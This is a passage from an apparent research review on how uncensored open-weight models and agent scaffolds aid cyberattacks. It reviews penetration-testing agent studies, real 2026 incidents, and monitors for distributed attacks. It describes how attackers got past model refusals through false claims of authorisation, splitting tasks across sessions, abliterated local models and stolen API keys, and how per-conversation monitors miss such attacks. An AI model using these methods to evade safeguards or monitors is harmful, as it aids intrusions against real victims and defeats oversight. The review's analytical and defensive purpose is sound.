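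Open-weight models can already do some of this work reliably. In Reflection AI's version of the DNA assembly task from the table above, 11 of the 13 models solved all ten problems at least once in three attempts, using ordinary programming tools and a free biology package. Both versions come from *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biological tasks for AI agents. According to *BioFirewall* (2026), a laboratory robot carried out protocols models had written for that benchmark and produced DNA with the expected sequence. Robots could therefore replace some of the manual skill novices lack, at least for standard procedures and for people with access to one.

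### Gains that nobody has measured together

Each of these studies adds something different to a different baseline. None of them tests one uncensored open-weight model on the same tasks under all five conditions: on its own, with search, with specialist software, with a closed model, and with all three additions together.

The gains from search and from a closed model's help can't be added together to predict the gain from using both. In a hypothetical example, a model completes 30% of a set of tasks alone, 50% with search and 55% with a closed model's help. If search and the closed model mostly supply the same missing facts, using both might raise the score only to 56%. If search supplies the facts and the closed model corrects the reasoning, the score could be well above 70%.

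The human trials also don't show how much a second or third model adds. Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues let people use several models, but neither study had a group with just one. In cybersecurity, RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial in which 157 people looked for software flaws and attacked test systems, half of them with AI tools. Comparing the two halves can show how much AI tools help overall, but not how much an attacker who already has an uncensored model would gain from another one.

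## Cyberattack scaffolds built around uncensored open-weight models

Breaking into a computer network takes many steps, each depending on the last, and much of the software for it runs from a command line, so hacking is well suited to a scaffold. An attacker can put an uncensored open-weight model inside one and run everything on private machines. The evidence is mixed on how much the scaffold adds. Wallace and colleagues gained almost nothing from extra scaffolding around gpt-oss, while several tests from 2026 showed that changing the scaffold could more than double a model's score.

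Much of the research comes from penetration testing, in which specialists break into a client's systems with permission and report the weaknesses. An agent built for this work can also attack systems without permission.

### The parts of a cyber agent

*Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) describes a penetration-testing agent of only 630 lines of code, small enough to show the usual parts clearly. A planner keeps a written list of finished and remaining tasks and chooses the next one. An executor carries it out by issuing commands, reading the results and correcting its mistakes. A memory stores findings, such as accounts the agent has taken over. The agent also needs a tool interface, which turns the model's requests into commands, and some check on whether a step worked.

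Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, sorted 200 failed runs of five such agents by cause:

| What went wrong | Share of failures | Part most responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tool or malformed command | 26% | Tool interface |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% | Tool interface |
| Forgot an earlier finding | 18% | Memory |
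| Committed too early to one route | 16% | Planner |
| Wrong balance between exploring and acting | 12% | Planner |
| Completed single stages but failed to connect them | 12% | Planner and memory |

These agents ran on closed models such as GPT-4o and GPT-5. A small open-weight model would probably produce more malformed commands.

The planner helps a model that loses sight of its goal during a long task. Happe and Cito tried a simpler coding scaffold with no way to manage a long attack, and it achieved the first break-in but not the later stages. But a planner still depends on the model's judgement. Deng and colleagues found that agents kept pursuing hopeless routes, or collected information and never used it, because they could not tell how many more steps a route needed.

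Cochise discards the executor after each task and starts a new one. This gives the model less text to read and keeps mistaken reasoning from carrying over into the next task. But the planner sees only a summary of what happened, so if the executor omits a finding or invents a success, the planner will base later steps on the error. Starting a new executor also doesn't undo changes to the target, so an account that the previous one locked by accident stays locked.

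Models use information less reliably as their context window (the text they can take in at once) fills up. In one test by Deng and colleagues, accuracy fell from 94% to 61% once the window was 80% full. With a separate memory for findings, the model doesn't have to keep everything in its context window, but the memory also preserves false findings unless something checks them first.

The tool interface can catch invalid commands. In tests of another agent, *APT-Agent* (2026), the model called modules from a library of attack tools 53 times, and 16 of those calls named a module that did not exist. A correction component repaired 10 of the 16, but it would not catch a well-formed command that was the wrong choice.

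In the same tests, the complete agent succeeded in 59 of 70 runs, compared with 50 without the correction component, 46 without the memory and 38 without either. Removing both led to 21 fewer successes, close to the sum of the 9 and 13 lost by removing each alone, so the two components seem to solve different problems.

*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find an input that makes a real program reach a chosen point in its code, a skill useful for discovering security flaws. Seven models solved an average of 19.3% of the tasks without feedback and 36.4% when a checking tool reported how close each attempt had come. Every model did better with feedback. Real targets rarely give such informative feedback. A failed login, for example, gives little indication of what to try next.

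An attacker can use ordinary programming to correct many of a weak model's command errors, but a long attack still needs good judgement about what to do next. Deng and colleagues found that better tools resolved 68% of the failures on web security puzzles that take one to three steps. On a test network of five machines, where an attack takes five to ten steps, 79% of the failures persisted despite better tools.

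### What a scaffold adds to a small local model

In *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, Probst, Happe and Cito (2026) tested small models that fit on one consumer graphics card. Each model attempted 12 privilege escalation cases, and a case counted as solved if the model succeeded in any of three runs. The researchers compared a basic scaffold with one that added five known techniques, with and without a short hint about where to look.

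| Model | Basic scaffold | With hints | With techniques | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, uncensored | 8% | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 8% | 17% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17% | 33% | 25% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 67% | not tested | not tested |

For the two small models, adding either the techniques or the hints alone solved at most one more case, while adding both raised the number solved from one to eight. Probst and colleagues conclude that these models find it harder to find a weakness than to exploit it. An attacker using a small model without a source of hints would therefore probably solve closer to 17% of cases than 67%.

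The small models matched GPT-4o's score with hints, but GPT-4o did not have the improved scaffold. GPT-4o mini reached 75% with both the hints and the improved scaffold, so the scaffold did not clearly eliminate the advantage of closed models. With 12 cases, each one changes a score by about 8 percentage points, and counting the best of three runs inflates every score relative to a single attempt.

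Only Llama 3.1 8B refused any of the tasks, so the researchers replaced it with an uncensored version. gpt-oss had also not refused the hacking puzzles in OpenAI's tests. These tasks resemble legitimate exercises, so the results don't show how often the original models would refuse to attack a named victim. They do suggest that removing refusals is a small part of making a cyber agent work.

### Changing the scaffold and keeping the model

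Researchers can separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's by running several models in several scaffolds. Shi and colleagues ran five Chinese models, most of them open-weight, in two general-purpose scaffolds, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code and Terminus 2. The table shows the share of program-input tasks each model solved with feedback.

| Model | Claude Code | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
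| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.0% | 20.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 23.3% | 1.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 10.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.0% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 0.0% |

An analysis of variance attributes about 78% of the variation in these ten scores to the scaffold and 17% to the model. The rest comes from chance and from how well particular models and scaffolds fit together. Kimi-K2.6 scored 16.7% in Kimi Code, its developer's own scaffold, and 35.0% in Claude Code. A closed-model company can therefore contribute to an open-weight agent by supplying only the scaffold.

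The same analysis gives a different result for the five older penetration-testing agents that Deng and colleagues ran with four closed models. On 104 web security puzzles, the model accounts for about 57% of the variation and the scaffold for 37%. These percentages depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers chose. If the models are similar and the scaffolds very different, the scaffold will look more important, and vice versa.

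Much of the difference in Shi and colleagues' test may come from one scaffold working badly. Kimi-K2.6 typically made over three times as many tool calls in Terminus 2 as in Kimi Code, but solved fewer tasks. This helps explain why the differences here were large while the gains for gpt-oss were small, since Wallace and colleagues were trying to improve a scaffold that already worked. An attacker with a poor scaffold can gain a lot by switching to a good one, but may gain little by adding to it further.

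In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) tested five scaffolds with one model that runs entirely on its user's own machines. Most of the team work at Alias Robotics, the security company behind the model. Out of 33 hacking puzzles, the model solved 15 with Claude Code, 15 with OpenAI's similar tool Codex, and 10, 10 and 7 with the other three scaffolds. The scaffold with the lowest score had a spending limit of $10 per puzzle, which may partly explain the result.

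There were 16 puzzles that none of the four main scaffolds solved. The four solved 19 puzzles in total when they could share findings while working, compared with 17 when they worked separately. This difference could easily be chance, since some puzzles changed between solved and unsolved when the researchers repeated them. Combining scaffolds seems to have only slightly increased the number of puzzles the model could solve.

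### Do better models need less scaffolding?

Deng and colleagues found some evidence that the choice of scaffold matters less with stronger models. If it became unimportant, attackers could soon stop worrying about it. Across the five older agents, scores on the web puzzles ranged from 27% to 39% with GPT-4o and from 40% to 49% with GPT-5. The researchers describe the gap between the highest and lowest scores as shrinking by about half in relative terms, but in percentage points it fell only from 12 to 9.

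Deng and colleagues then built a new scaffold that outperformed four older ones. With Claude Opus 4.5 in its reasoning mode, the new scaffold solved 91% of the puzzles, while the older ones solved between 51% and 60%. Researchers have an incentive to tune their own system more carefully than its rivals, but a 31-point lead over the best older scaffold is hard to explain by tuning alone. On the network of five machines, the new scaffold took over four machines and the older ones took over at most two.

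Studies outside cybersecurity also disagree about how much the scaffold matters. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that scores on a programming test ranged over 20 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only about 4 points with the later Opus 4 and 4.5. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), where "harness" means scaffold, cites a 34-point difference between two scaffolds for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison of five models on general assistant tasks in which the scaffold changed a model's score by up to 28 points.

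Some of the narrowing probably occurs because strong models already solve most of an easy test, which leaves the scaffold less to improve. Happe and Cito expect frontier models to need less scaffolding for a given task as they improve, but they think small open-weight models will keep benefiting from it. That makes scaffolds more important to an attacker who can't run the best models.

### How cheaply an attacker can improve an agent

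A comparison of finished scaffolds leaves out the attacker's ability to keep improving one. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, argue that a risk assessment should include whatever an attacker can do with a given amount of computing power. They studied five freedoms:

- trying the whole task again
- allowing more steps in each attempt
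- having the model rewrite its instructions after a failure
- fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts
- having the model redesign the scaffold's workflow

They ran Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters, inside an existing scaffold. Their threat model excluded help from a stronger model or any other outside source because, they reasoned, such help would make it unclear how much of the danger came from the open-weight model. Their results therefore show what an attacker might achieve before adding the closed models or search tools that this kind of attacker could also use.

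On InterCode CTF, a set of puzzles from a competition for high-school students, the basic agent solved 58% in one attempt. Eight hours of computing on an H100, a graphics processor for data centres, cost less than $36. It raised the success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to at least 81%, or roughly eight more of the 36 test puzzles.

That gain came in a setting that allows retries. An attacker who has a copy of a program can restore it after each failure and try again. Wei and colleagues call this a "non-stateful" environment because earlier attempts don't affect later ones. A live system is often "stateful". It may lock an account after several wrong passwords or block the attacker's address, so the researchers allowed only one attempt in stateful environments.

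When retries were allowed, the most effective method was having the model rewrite its instructions after each failure. The budget allowed at most 15 rounds of rewriting, compared with 33 plain attempts, but the rewritten instructions made the search more efficient. The comparison partly reflects the number of attempts, since the 58% is for a single attempt and the higher figure counts success in any of several.

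Without retries, the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand. Allowing more steps per attempt helped only up to 40 steps, which used about 2.5 of the eight hours. Fine-tuning took 7.1 hours, including collecting 33 successful attempts and testing the result. It improved performance on new puzzles from the same competition, but longer training on the same examples made the model's attempts less varied, which reduced the benefit of retrying. To prepare in these ways, the attacker must also be able to build practice tasks that resemble the real target.

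Hacking suits this approach because success is often obvious, so an agent can learn from its successes without an expert grading its attempts. Every puzzle in the experiment had a hidden answer and a tool that checked it perfectly, but an intruder looking for valuable files in an unfamiliar company has no such tool.

The experiment is good evidence that testing with a fixed agent can understate the risk, but weaker evidence of how large the effect is elsewhere. The puzzles were easy by professional standards, and retrying helped gpt-oss much less on harder ones. Wei and colleagues also found that extra steps did not fix some failures, because the agent kept repeating the same command or filled its context window.

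### What local hosting gives an attacker and what it costs

An agent connected to a closed model sends the provider almost everything it does, including what Probst and colleagues list as command histories, system output and sensitive configuration details. A legitimate tester could expose a client's secrets this way, and a criminal gives the provider evidence. A single refusal or ban can also stop an automated attack halfway through. A local model avoids these problems, though the victim's own security systems can still record the attack.

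The best open-weight models are too large for an ordinary computer, so running a model locally means using a weaker one or getting expensive hardware. Even with small models, Probst and colleagues limited the context to about 8,000 tokens because memory is usually the bottleneck on a local machine. An agent with such a short context has to discard or compress its history sooner, which makes it more likely to lose a finding.

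Small models can also use more computing power than their size suggests. In Probst and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B produced almost four times as much text as GPT-4o mini. Computing use also depends on the scaffold. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' local model solved 15 of the 33 puzzles with both Claude Code and Codex, but it read about 1.01 billion tokens with Claude Code and 339 million with Codex. Much of that is repeated text, because the model rereads the history at every turn.

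An attacker who rents hardware would still avoid the model's safeguards, but the hosting company would have a customer account and payment records. Renting an H100 cost about $4.50 an hour at the prices Wei and colleagues used.

### Should researchers publish these agents?

Happe and Cito released Cochise so that researchers could compare models and repeat one another's experiments. They also published records of its attacks, which others can study without building a test network. They acknowledge that readable code could help criminals, but argue that the danger comes mainly from the language model because the scaffold is small. They add that malicious users typically use ready-made attack tools rather than build their own.

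Both arguments have weaknesses. A published agent is a ready-made tool. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that someone had used an open-source scaffold to hack Thailand's finance ministry by July 2026. The argument that the danger lies in the model is strongest for closed models, which have a provider's safeguards. Small local models have no such safeguards, and Happe and Cito expect them to gain the most from a scaffold.

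Defenders have strong reasons to want open tools. Many organisations can't afford a human penetration tester, and an automated agent could find their weaknesses before an attacker does. Closed models can also refuse to help defenders. Happe and colleagues report that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company investigated with an open-weight model because Claude Opus had refused to help.

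One argument against publishing an agent is that it can become more dangerous after release. Anyone can replace its model with a better one, and the developers can't prevent it. Happe and colleagues report that Cochise's results improved 16- to 25-fold with newer models. Researchers have often justified releasing such agents by saying they were too weak for real attacks, but this can stop being true within months.

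Security researchers who find a flaw in a product normally tell its maker privately and publish the details once a fix is available. That compromise does not work well here either. A general-purpose agent does not depend on one flaw, so there is no single company to warn and no fix to wait for. Built-in restrictions on what the agent may attack can prevent accidents, but a malicious user can delete them if the code is open.

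Happe and colleagues conclude that autonomous agents favour attackers in the short term, though they may help defenders later. They support open-weight models for defensive use, but recommend that developers keep models with offensive hacking abilities closed and check who their customers are. Both recommendations are hard to satisfy together because a model that can find a flaw for a defender can usually find it for an attacker too. Legal controls have had a similar problem. A 2013 international agreement covered exports of intrusion software, but the United States declined to implement it as written after researchers and companies objected, and negotiators later narrowed it to protect ordinary security work.

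Keeping one more ordinary agent private would probably achieve little. Deng and colleagues identified 28 candidate systems published between 2023 and 2025, and in Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' test the general programming tools outperformed the specialised security scaffolds. Whether to release a scaffold matters more when it does much better than what is already available, like the one Deng and colleagues released as open source, which raised their score from 60% to 91%.

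Happe and colleagues recommend testing an agent with at least two models before publication and explaining how others could modify it for misuse. The choice of models matters as much as the number. Happe and Cito's main evaluation of Cochise used the closed models Gemini-3-Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so it does not measure how much the scaffold would add to an uncensored model running on an attacker's own machine.

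## Recorded attacks that mixed open-weight and commercial models

Investigators described several cases in 2026 of attackers using multiple AI models together. Few closely resemble the experiments, in which a closed model does harmless subtasks and an open-weight model does the malicious ones. BOSSAI, a set of agents run by one person in Taiwan, comes closest. In most of the other cases, the attacker used a closed model in the attack itself, often by passing the work off as legitimate.

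Security firms often use "commercial" to describe any model that a company offers as a service. Most of these models are closed, but the term can also cover open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's, when people use them through a company's servers.

### BOSSAI

*BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis in November 2026, describes one operator who used 12 AI agents to target hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The targets included emergency services, banks, universities and military systems. The evidence comes from the operator's server. According to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026), the server held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations, the operator's command history and victims' data.

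The agents had different jobs, such as managing servers, scanning for weaknesses, writing reports and breaking in. *Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes some agents as active and others as idle, so fewer than 12 were doing the work. Acronis calls the system a "mesh" of agents working together, but The Hacker News reports that they did not communicate with each other. The operator pasted one agent's output into another by hand.

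Commercial models helped build the infrastructure but refused every request to find or exploit a weakness. Chinese open-weight models with their refusals intact also declined, and warned the operator about computer crime laws. The operator therefore ran abliterated models locally for almost all of the attacking.

These models were less effective, and limited computing power held them back further. One person had to sort through their large output and many mistakes. In one case, a scanning tool rather than a model falsely reported a critical flaw at Taiwan's national disaster-response centre. The agents had been told not to bother the operator, and they skipped potentially valuable targets, including a Honduran military base, because they judged them out of scope.

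The agents got into, or collected data from, about ten organisations in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand, at most about 5% of those they targeted. In Thailand they picked out 489 possible targets at 45 institutions and took data from three universities. In Taiwan they took emergency dispatch records covering seven districts of Taipei, with times and street-level locations. They also found a fire department platform that showed patient data from 2018 without a login. Acronis lists medical data among the confirmed thefts, but The Hacker News points out that the detailed account of this platform describes the records only as exposed.

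The commercial models probably saved the operator a lot of work in setting up the system, but they did not help with the break-ins, where their help would have made the most difference. In the earlier invented example, a pair of models did well because the hard part was harmless and the malicious part was easy. For BOSSAI, finding and exploiting weaknesses was both hard and openly malicious, so the refusals limited what the combination could do. Several of the successful attacks were against very weak defences, such as a dispatch technology supplier's database that still had its default password.

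Nobody has tested how far the operator would have got with the local models alone, or with ordinary scanning software and no AI. Several of the commercial models requested proof that the work was legal and refused when the operator provided none. Acronis doesn't know how they would have responded to forged proof of permission.

Acronis is highly confident that the operator is a single person. Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) connects BOSSAI with a Taiwanese investigation into ambulance data allegedly sold to funeral homes. That investigation has three suspects, two of them in detention. If this is the same case, other people may have helped sell the data even if only one ran the agents.

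### Four groups that used Claude and DeepSeek

False claims of permission worked much better for four groups that the security company CrowdStrike investigated. The groups were active between May and August 2026, and all four had left their AI infrastructure publicly accessible on web servers. WIRED reported the findings in October, and Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises them. Between them, the groups used mostly versions of Claude, with some of DeepSeek's open-weight models.

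| Language of the group | Models named for the group | Reported victims |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish and English | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro | At least 15 organisations, in a campaign against Argentine health care |
| Chinese | Mainly Claude Opus 4.8, also Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek Chat | Government targets in Brazil and Colombia |
| Russian | Not listed separately | Multiple targets, apparently for money |
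| Indonesian | Not listed separately | Indonesian and Bangladeshi government domains, some private targets |

The Spanish- and English-speaking group built a scaffold in which a supervising agent, running in Claude Code, chose the steps of an attack and an executing agent carried them out. The Chinese-speaking group had Claude Code gather information about a target, and once a person had chosen a course of action, the agent attacked without further direction. The other two groups used simpler, publicly available scaffolds and still broke into their targets.

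In these attacks the closed models did the planning and much of the hacking. The groups often persuaded the models that the work was authorised security testing. Jones and colleagues expected attackers not to need a second model when a closed model could be persuaded to help.

The attackers still had reasons to use several models. Safeguards differ from model to model, "even from one company", CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told WIRED, so an attacker could choose whichever model would accept a given request. The Chinese-speaking group reached Claude through a proxy service in China that could fall back on other AI tools, so an attack could continue if one model became unavailable. Cost probably mattered too. The attackers nearly always used older models, which Meyers compared to how legitimate customers save money.

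Bot Mutiny does not say which model the executing agent ran on or which steps Claude had refused, so it is unclear how much DeepSeek contributed. If DeepSeek only handled routine work, the groups could have attacked the same targets without it, but at a higher price.

Meyers also said that the attacks used no new software flaws. The groups used AI to quickly search many places for common security failings. People did some of the early probing and then handed the work to agents.

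### One scaffold with different models

A different group, which CrowdStrike calls VAPOR PANDA and links to China, relied more on DeepSeek. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) says the group used DeepSeek and another commercial model inside ARTEX, an open-source scaffold for penetration testing. The group targeted more than 200 organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), it got deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, and probably a third, and compromised an interior ministry in the Middle East. CrowdStrike saw a single control server attack targets in at least 14 countries within 11 days.

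*ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes a person directing a hierarchy of agents that shared their findings and changed course when blocked. BOSSAI's operator had to pass findings along by hand. In one intrusion, the agents read about 1.4 billion tokens for planning alone, which would take a single consumer graphics card a very long time. To work at this pace, an attacker probably needs a hosted model or a lot of hardware, even if the weights are free.

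CrowdStrike has not identified the second model, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it added a capability that DeepSeek lacked, checked DeepSeek's output or served as a backup.

An unknown attacker also used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions and stole data, according to CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports that this attacker used Claude agents. Two attackers thus used the same free scaffold with different models, and an attacker who lost access to one model could presumably switch to another without starting again.

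The security firm Hunt.io found that a Chinese-speaking operator had used both Claude Code and DeepSeek in intrusions in four countries. It then described a separate campaign in *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026). The targets included the archives of a Taiwanese political party, and the attacker again used commercial models to help carry out the operation.

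Having several tools did not always help attackers. Cybersecurity Dive reports a case from the security company Palo Alto Networks in which a Chinese-speaking attacker used DeepSeek to launch an autonomous campaign, also tried Western tools including Claude Code, and eventually went back to working manually. Enterprise DNA, a business site, adds that the campaign targeted more than 460 servers and that the attacker turned to DeepSeek after safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI blocked the attempts. If that order is right, this attacker switched to an open-weight model because of refusals, as BOSSAI's operator had, and the replacement again fell short.

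### What Anthropic could see of other models

A provider usually sees only its own part of a combined attack. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts and used Claude to produce fake political news. Claude wrote at least 1,500 headlines, 300 false stories and 1,500 descriptions of images to go with them. Claude could not generate images, so Anthropic infers that the person probably entered the descriptions into other companies' models.

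In this simple combination, each model does something the other cannot. The image generator's provider might have seen only a request for an ordinary picture of a crowd or a politician, without the false story it was meant to illustrate. However, the first model did not refuse its share of the malicious work either. Anthropic found no evidence that the videos reached people beyond the accounts that posted them.

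In another case, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The attacker's agents gathered information, reviewed code and vetted findings from different AI models. A second model can help with vetting even if it is no more skilled than the first, because it may make different mistakes, whereas the copies of gpt-oss that Wallace and colleagues polled made the same ones.

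The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 organisations. That is a much higher success rate than BOSSAI's, although many of BOSSAI's hundreds of targets may have received only a quick scan. Anthropic does not report how many false findings the vetting removed or which other models were used. Claude also helped to develop an attack that exploited a previously undocumented flaw in website software and worked against at least four sites. The higher rate may therefore have little to do with using several models.

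In a third case, a Russian-speaking criminal ran an open-source attack scaffold through what Anthropic calls a "local model gateway". A gateway passes requests from a scaffold to one or more models. It can run on the attacker's machine even if the models run elsewhere, so the phrase is weak evidence that this attacker used a local open-weight model.

### Using other people's AI accounts

The same criminal stole access to several companies' models. The attacker tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing its API keys, the credentials that let a program send requests to a paid model. The keys belonged to accounts with more than one provider. The attacker then switched to these keys for further intrusions, and in about four days tried similar methods on roughly thirty AI companies. The stated aim was to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt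 to do so failed.

Stolen keys solve some of the problems that BOSSAI's operator had with local models. They let an attacker use a strong model without supplying the hardware or paying for it, and the provider's records attribute the requests to the victim. Anthropic says the French hacktivist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, with its requests mixed in with those of the keys' owners. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

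A stolen key doesn't remove a closed model's refusals, so it can't replace an uncensored model for requests the closed model refuses. The key may also stop working at any time if the owner notices the bill or the provider revokes it.

Some people who buy cheap access to a closed model may be getting a different one. Anthropic found a group that sold discounted access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to another model and stole their credentials. Records from an attacker's server can therefore list the wrong model if the attacker went through a reseller. The Chinese-speaking group in CrowdStrike's investigation reached Claude through an intermediary, but there is no sign that the intermediary substituted another model.

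### Splitting up the work for one closed model

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a campaign that needed no open-weight model and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers put Claude inside a scaffold that divided each intrusion into smaller technical tasks, and they presented the work as defensive testing for a security company. They targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved important steps.

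Claude did the hard and malicious parts of the campaign, so the attackers did not need to use a weaker model for them. But Anthropic could see the requests, and it detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and banned the accounts. BOSSAI's operator used weaker models, but no provider could monitor their use.

Claude, though a strong model, sometimes reported login details that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results. The attackers behind a separate 2026 campaign against Taiwan's government seem to have automated some of that checking. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*, their scaffold logged six rounds of verification before accepting a finding. Its models had refused to attack until the operators described the whole operation as authorised testing.

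Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, found from attackers' prompt logs that they used task decomposition, splitting risky actions across several sessions and files. Talos considers this an effective way around safeguards. In one set of activity, which Talos calls Hephaestus, the attackers designed their whole platform to keep requests from looking malicious, with considerable success. Mascellino (2026), in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, adds that attackers got past safeguards by claiming to own the systems involved.

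The logs are good evidence that real attackers split up tasks, which was only an assumption in the experiments. They are weaker evidence that attackers combine models, because an attacker can send every piece to the same model. They also don't show how often the models would have refused the same work if it had come in a single request.

Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones mainly in how they organise AI and other tools into a working operation (orchestration), and no longer in technical skill. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), reports that about 560 of the accounts (67.3%) had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware.

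The emphasis on orchestration fits ARTEX and the French hacktivist well. But all 832 accounts belonged to people whom Anthropic had caught breaking its rules on Claude. Someone who asked Claude only for harmless subtasks and did the rest elsewhere would be much less likely to appear among them. We therefore can't use the study to estimate how common the method in Jones and colleagues' experiments is.

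### Which attacks come to light

Investigators learned about many of these cases because the attackers were careless. The four groups CrowdStrike described had left their servers open, VAPOR PANDA's control server sometimes exposed its files, and the attacker in South Korea had left records of Claude sessions in open directories. More careful groups may combine models more effectively and leave much less evidence. Or they may avoid combining models, since each additional provider is another company that could notice the attack.

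The security firms that publish most of this evidence also sell protection against such attacks. In *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*, Geller (2026) reports CrowdStrike's warning that low-skilled hackers were likely to become much more dangerous within a year. In *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*, Nicole (2026) reports that Meyers said the company had tracked 26 "agentic adversaries" in 30 days. That count depends heavily on what the company calls agentic. Details that make AI attacks sound less impressive, such as BOSSAI's many errors and the lack of new flaws in the four groups' attacks, are easier to believe when they come from these firms.

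Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, and notes that they have extra safeguards against it. The safeguards may well be the reason, though Anthropic has an interest in showing that they work. CrowdStrike's finding that attackers mostly used older models suggests that price could also have played a part.

Attackers who use only local models are the hardest to count because no AI provider sees their requests, and the victim's logs might record the break-in without showing that a model was involved. Alger (2026) reports that the security company ThreatDown found 6,644 models on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored", and that these had more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. Many of those downloads could be automated or repeated, and most users may have lawful purposes. But even a tiny share of malicious users could mean many more attackers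 than the public cases include.

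## What providers can detect when an attacker spreads out the work

When an attacker uses a closed model only for the harmless part of a harmful project, the provider sees a customer asking ordinary questions. The provider has the requests and answers, the time of each request, account details and payment records, but it cannot see what the customer does with the answers.

Models rarely refuse when an attacker splits a harmful aim into neutral questions. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an uncensored Qwen model to turn each of 600 harmful aims into five such questions. Eight other models answered almost 90% of the questions without any refusal. The closed model GPT-5.2 refused 1.8% outright and another 19.2% in part, and the paper warns that a partial refusal can still contain useful fragments.

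Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a similar combination to test monitors. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b supervised several closed GPT-5.2 agents, each given only a narrow task. In a standard scaffold, gpt-oss alone solved none of a set of difficult hacking puzzles, while the combination solved 37–40%. A monitor that read each agent's conversation separately caught only about a fifth of these attacks. It caught nearly all of them when the subtasks were in a single conversation.

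A stateful monitor is meant to recover the missing context. It has to link related requests, track what the user has received and decide when to intervene.

### Linking the requests

The simplest way to link requests is by account, but the person in Bangladesh who produced fake news with Claude rotated through 29 accounts. Several research teams therefore link requests by content. An embedding model turns each request into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the monitor searches for earlier requests with lists close to the new one's.

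Searching for questions with similar meanings can miss a connection, because questions from the same project may have little else in common. Liao and colleagues give the harmless example of someone building a robot, who might ask about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. They trained a small embedding model to place questions from the same project close together. For each new question, their system retrieves the closest earlier ones, and a language model judges whether all of them together suggest a harmful aim.

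With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the system recognised 52% of harmful questions when it retrieved one earlier question and 74% when it retrieved five. About 91% of its alarms were correct in both cases. When the researchers supplied five questions known to come from the same project, it recognised 77%, so it missed almost a quarter of the harmful questions even with correct links.

They also tested the retrieval step among 50,000 real user requests from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The closest match came from the right project 96% of the time, but only 77% when they added five similar questions from other projects for each test question. Harmful projects were much harder to link than that average suggests. In the most difficult test, the five embedding models they compared found the right match for only 51–62% of harmful questions, versus 88–96% of harmless ones. A large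 service receives many similar questions about sensitive subjects, so the lower figures are probably more realistic.

In Brown and colleagues' system, an ordinary monitor scores each request for suspicion as it arrives, and the system then adds the request to the group it most resembles. Once a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, which can come from different accounts, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to refuse. About 99% of requests pass with almost no extra delay.

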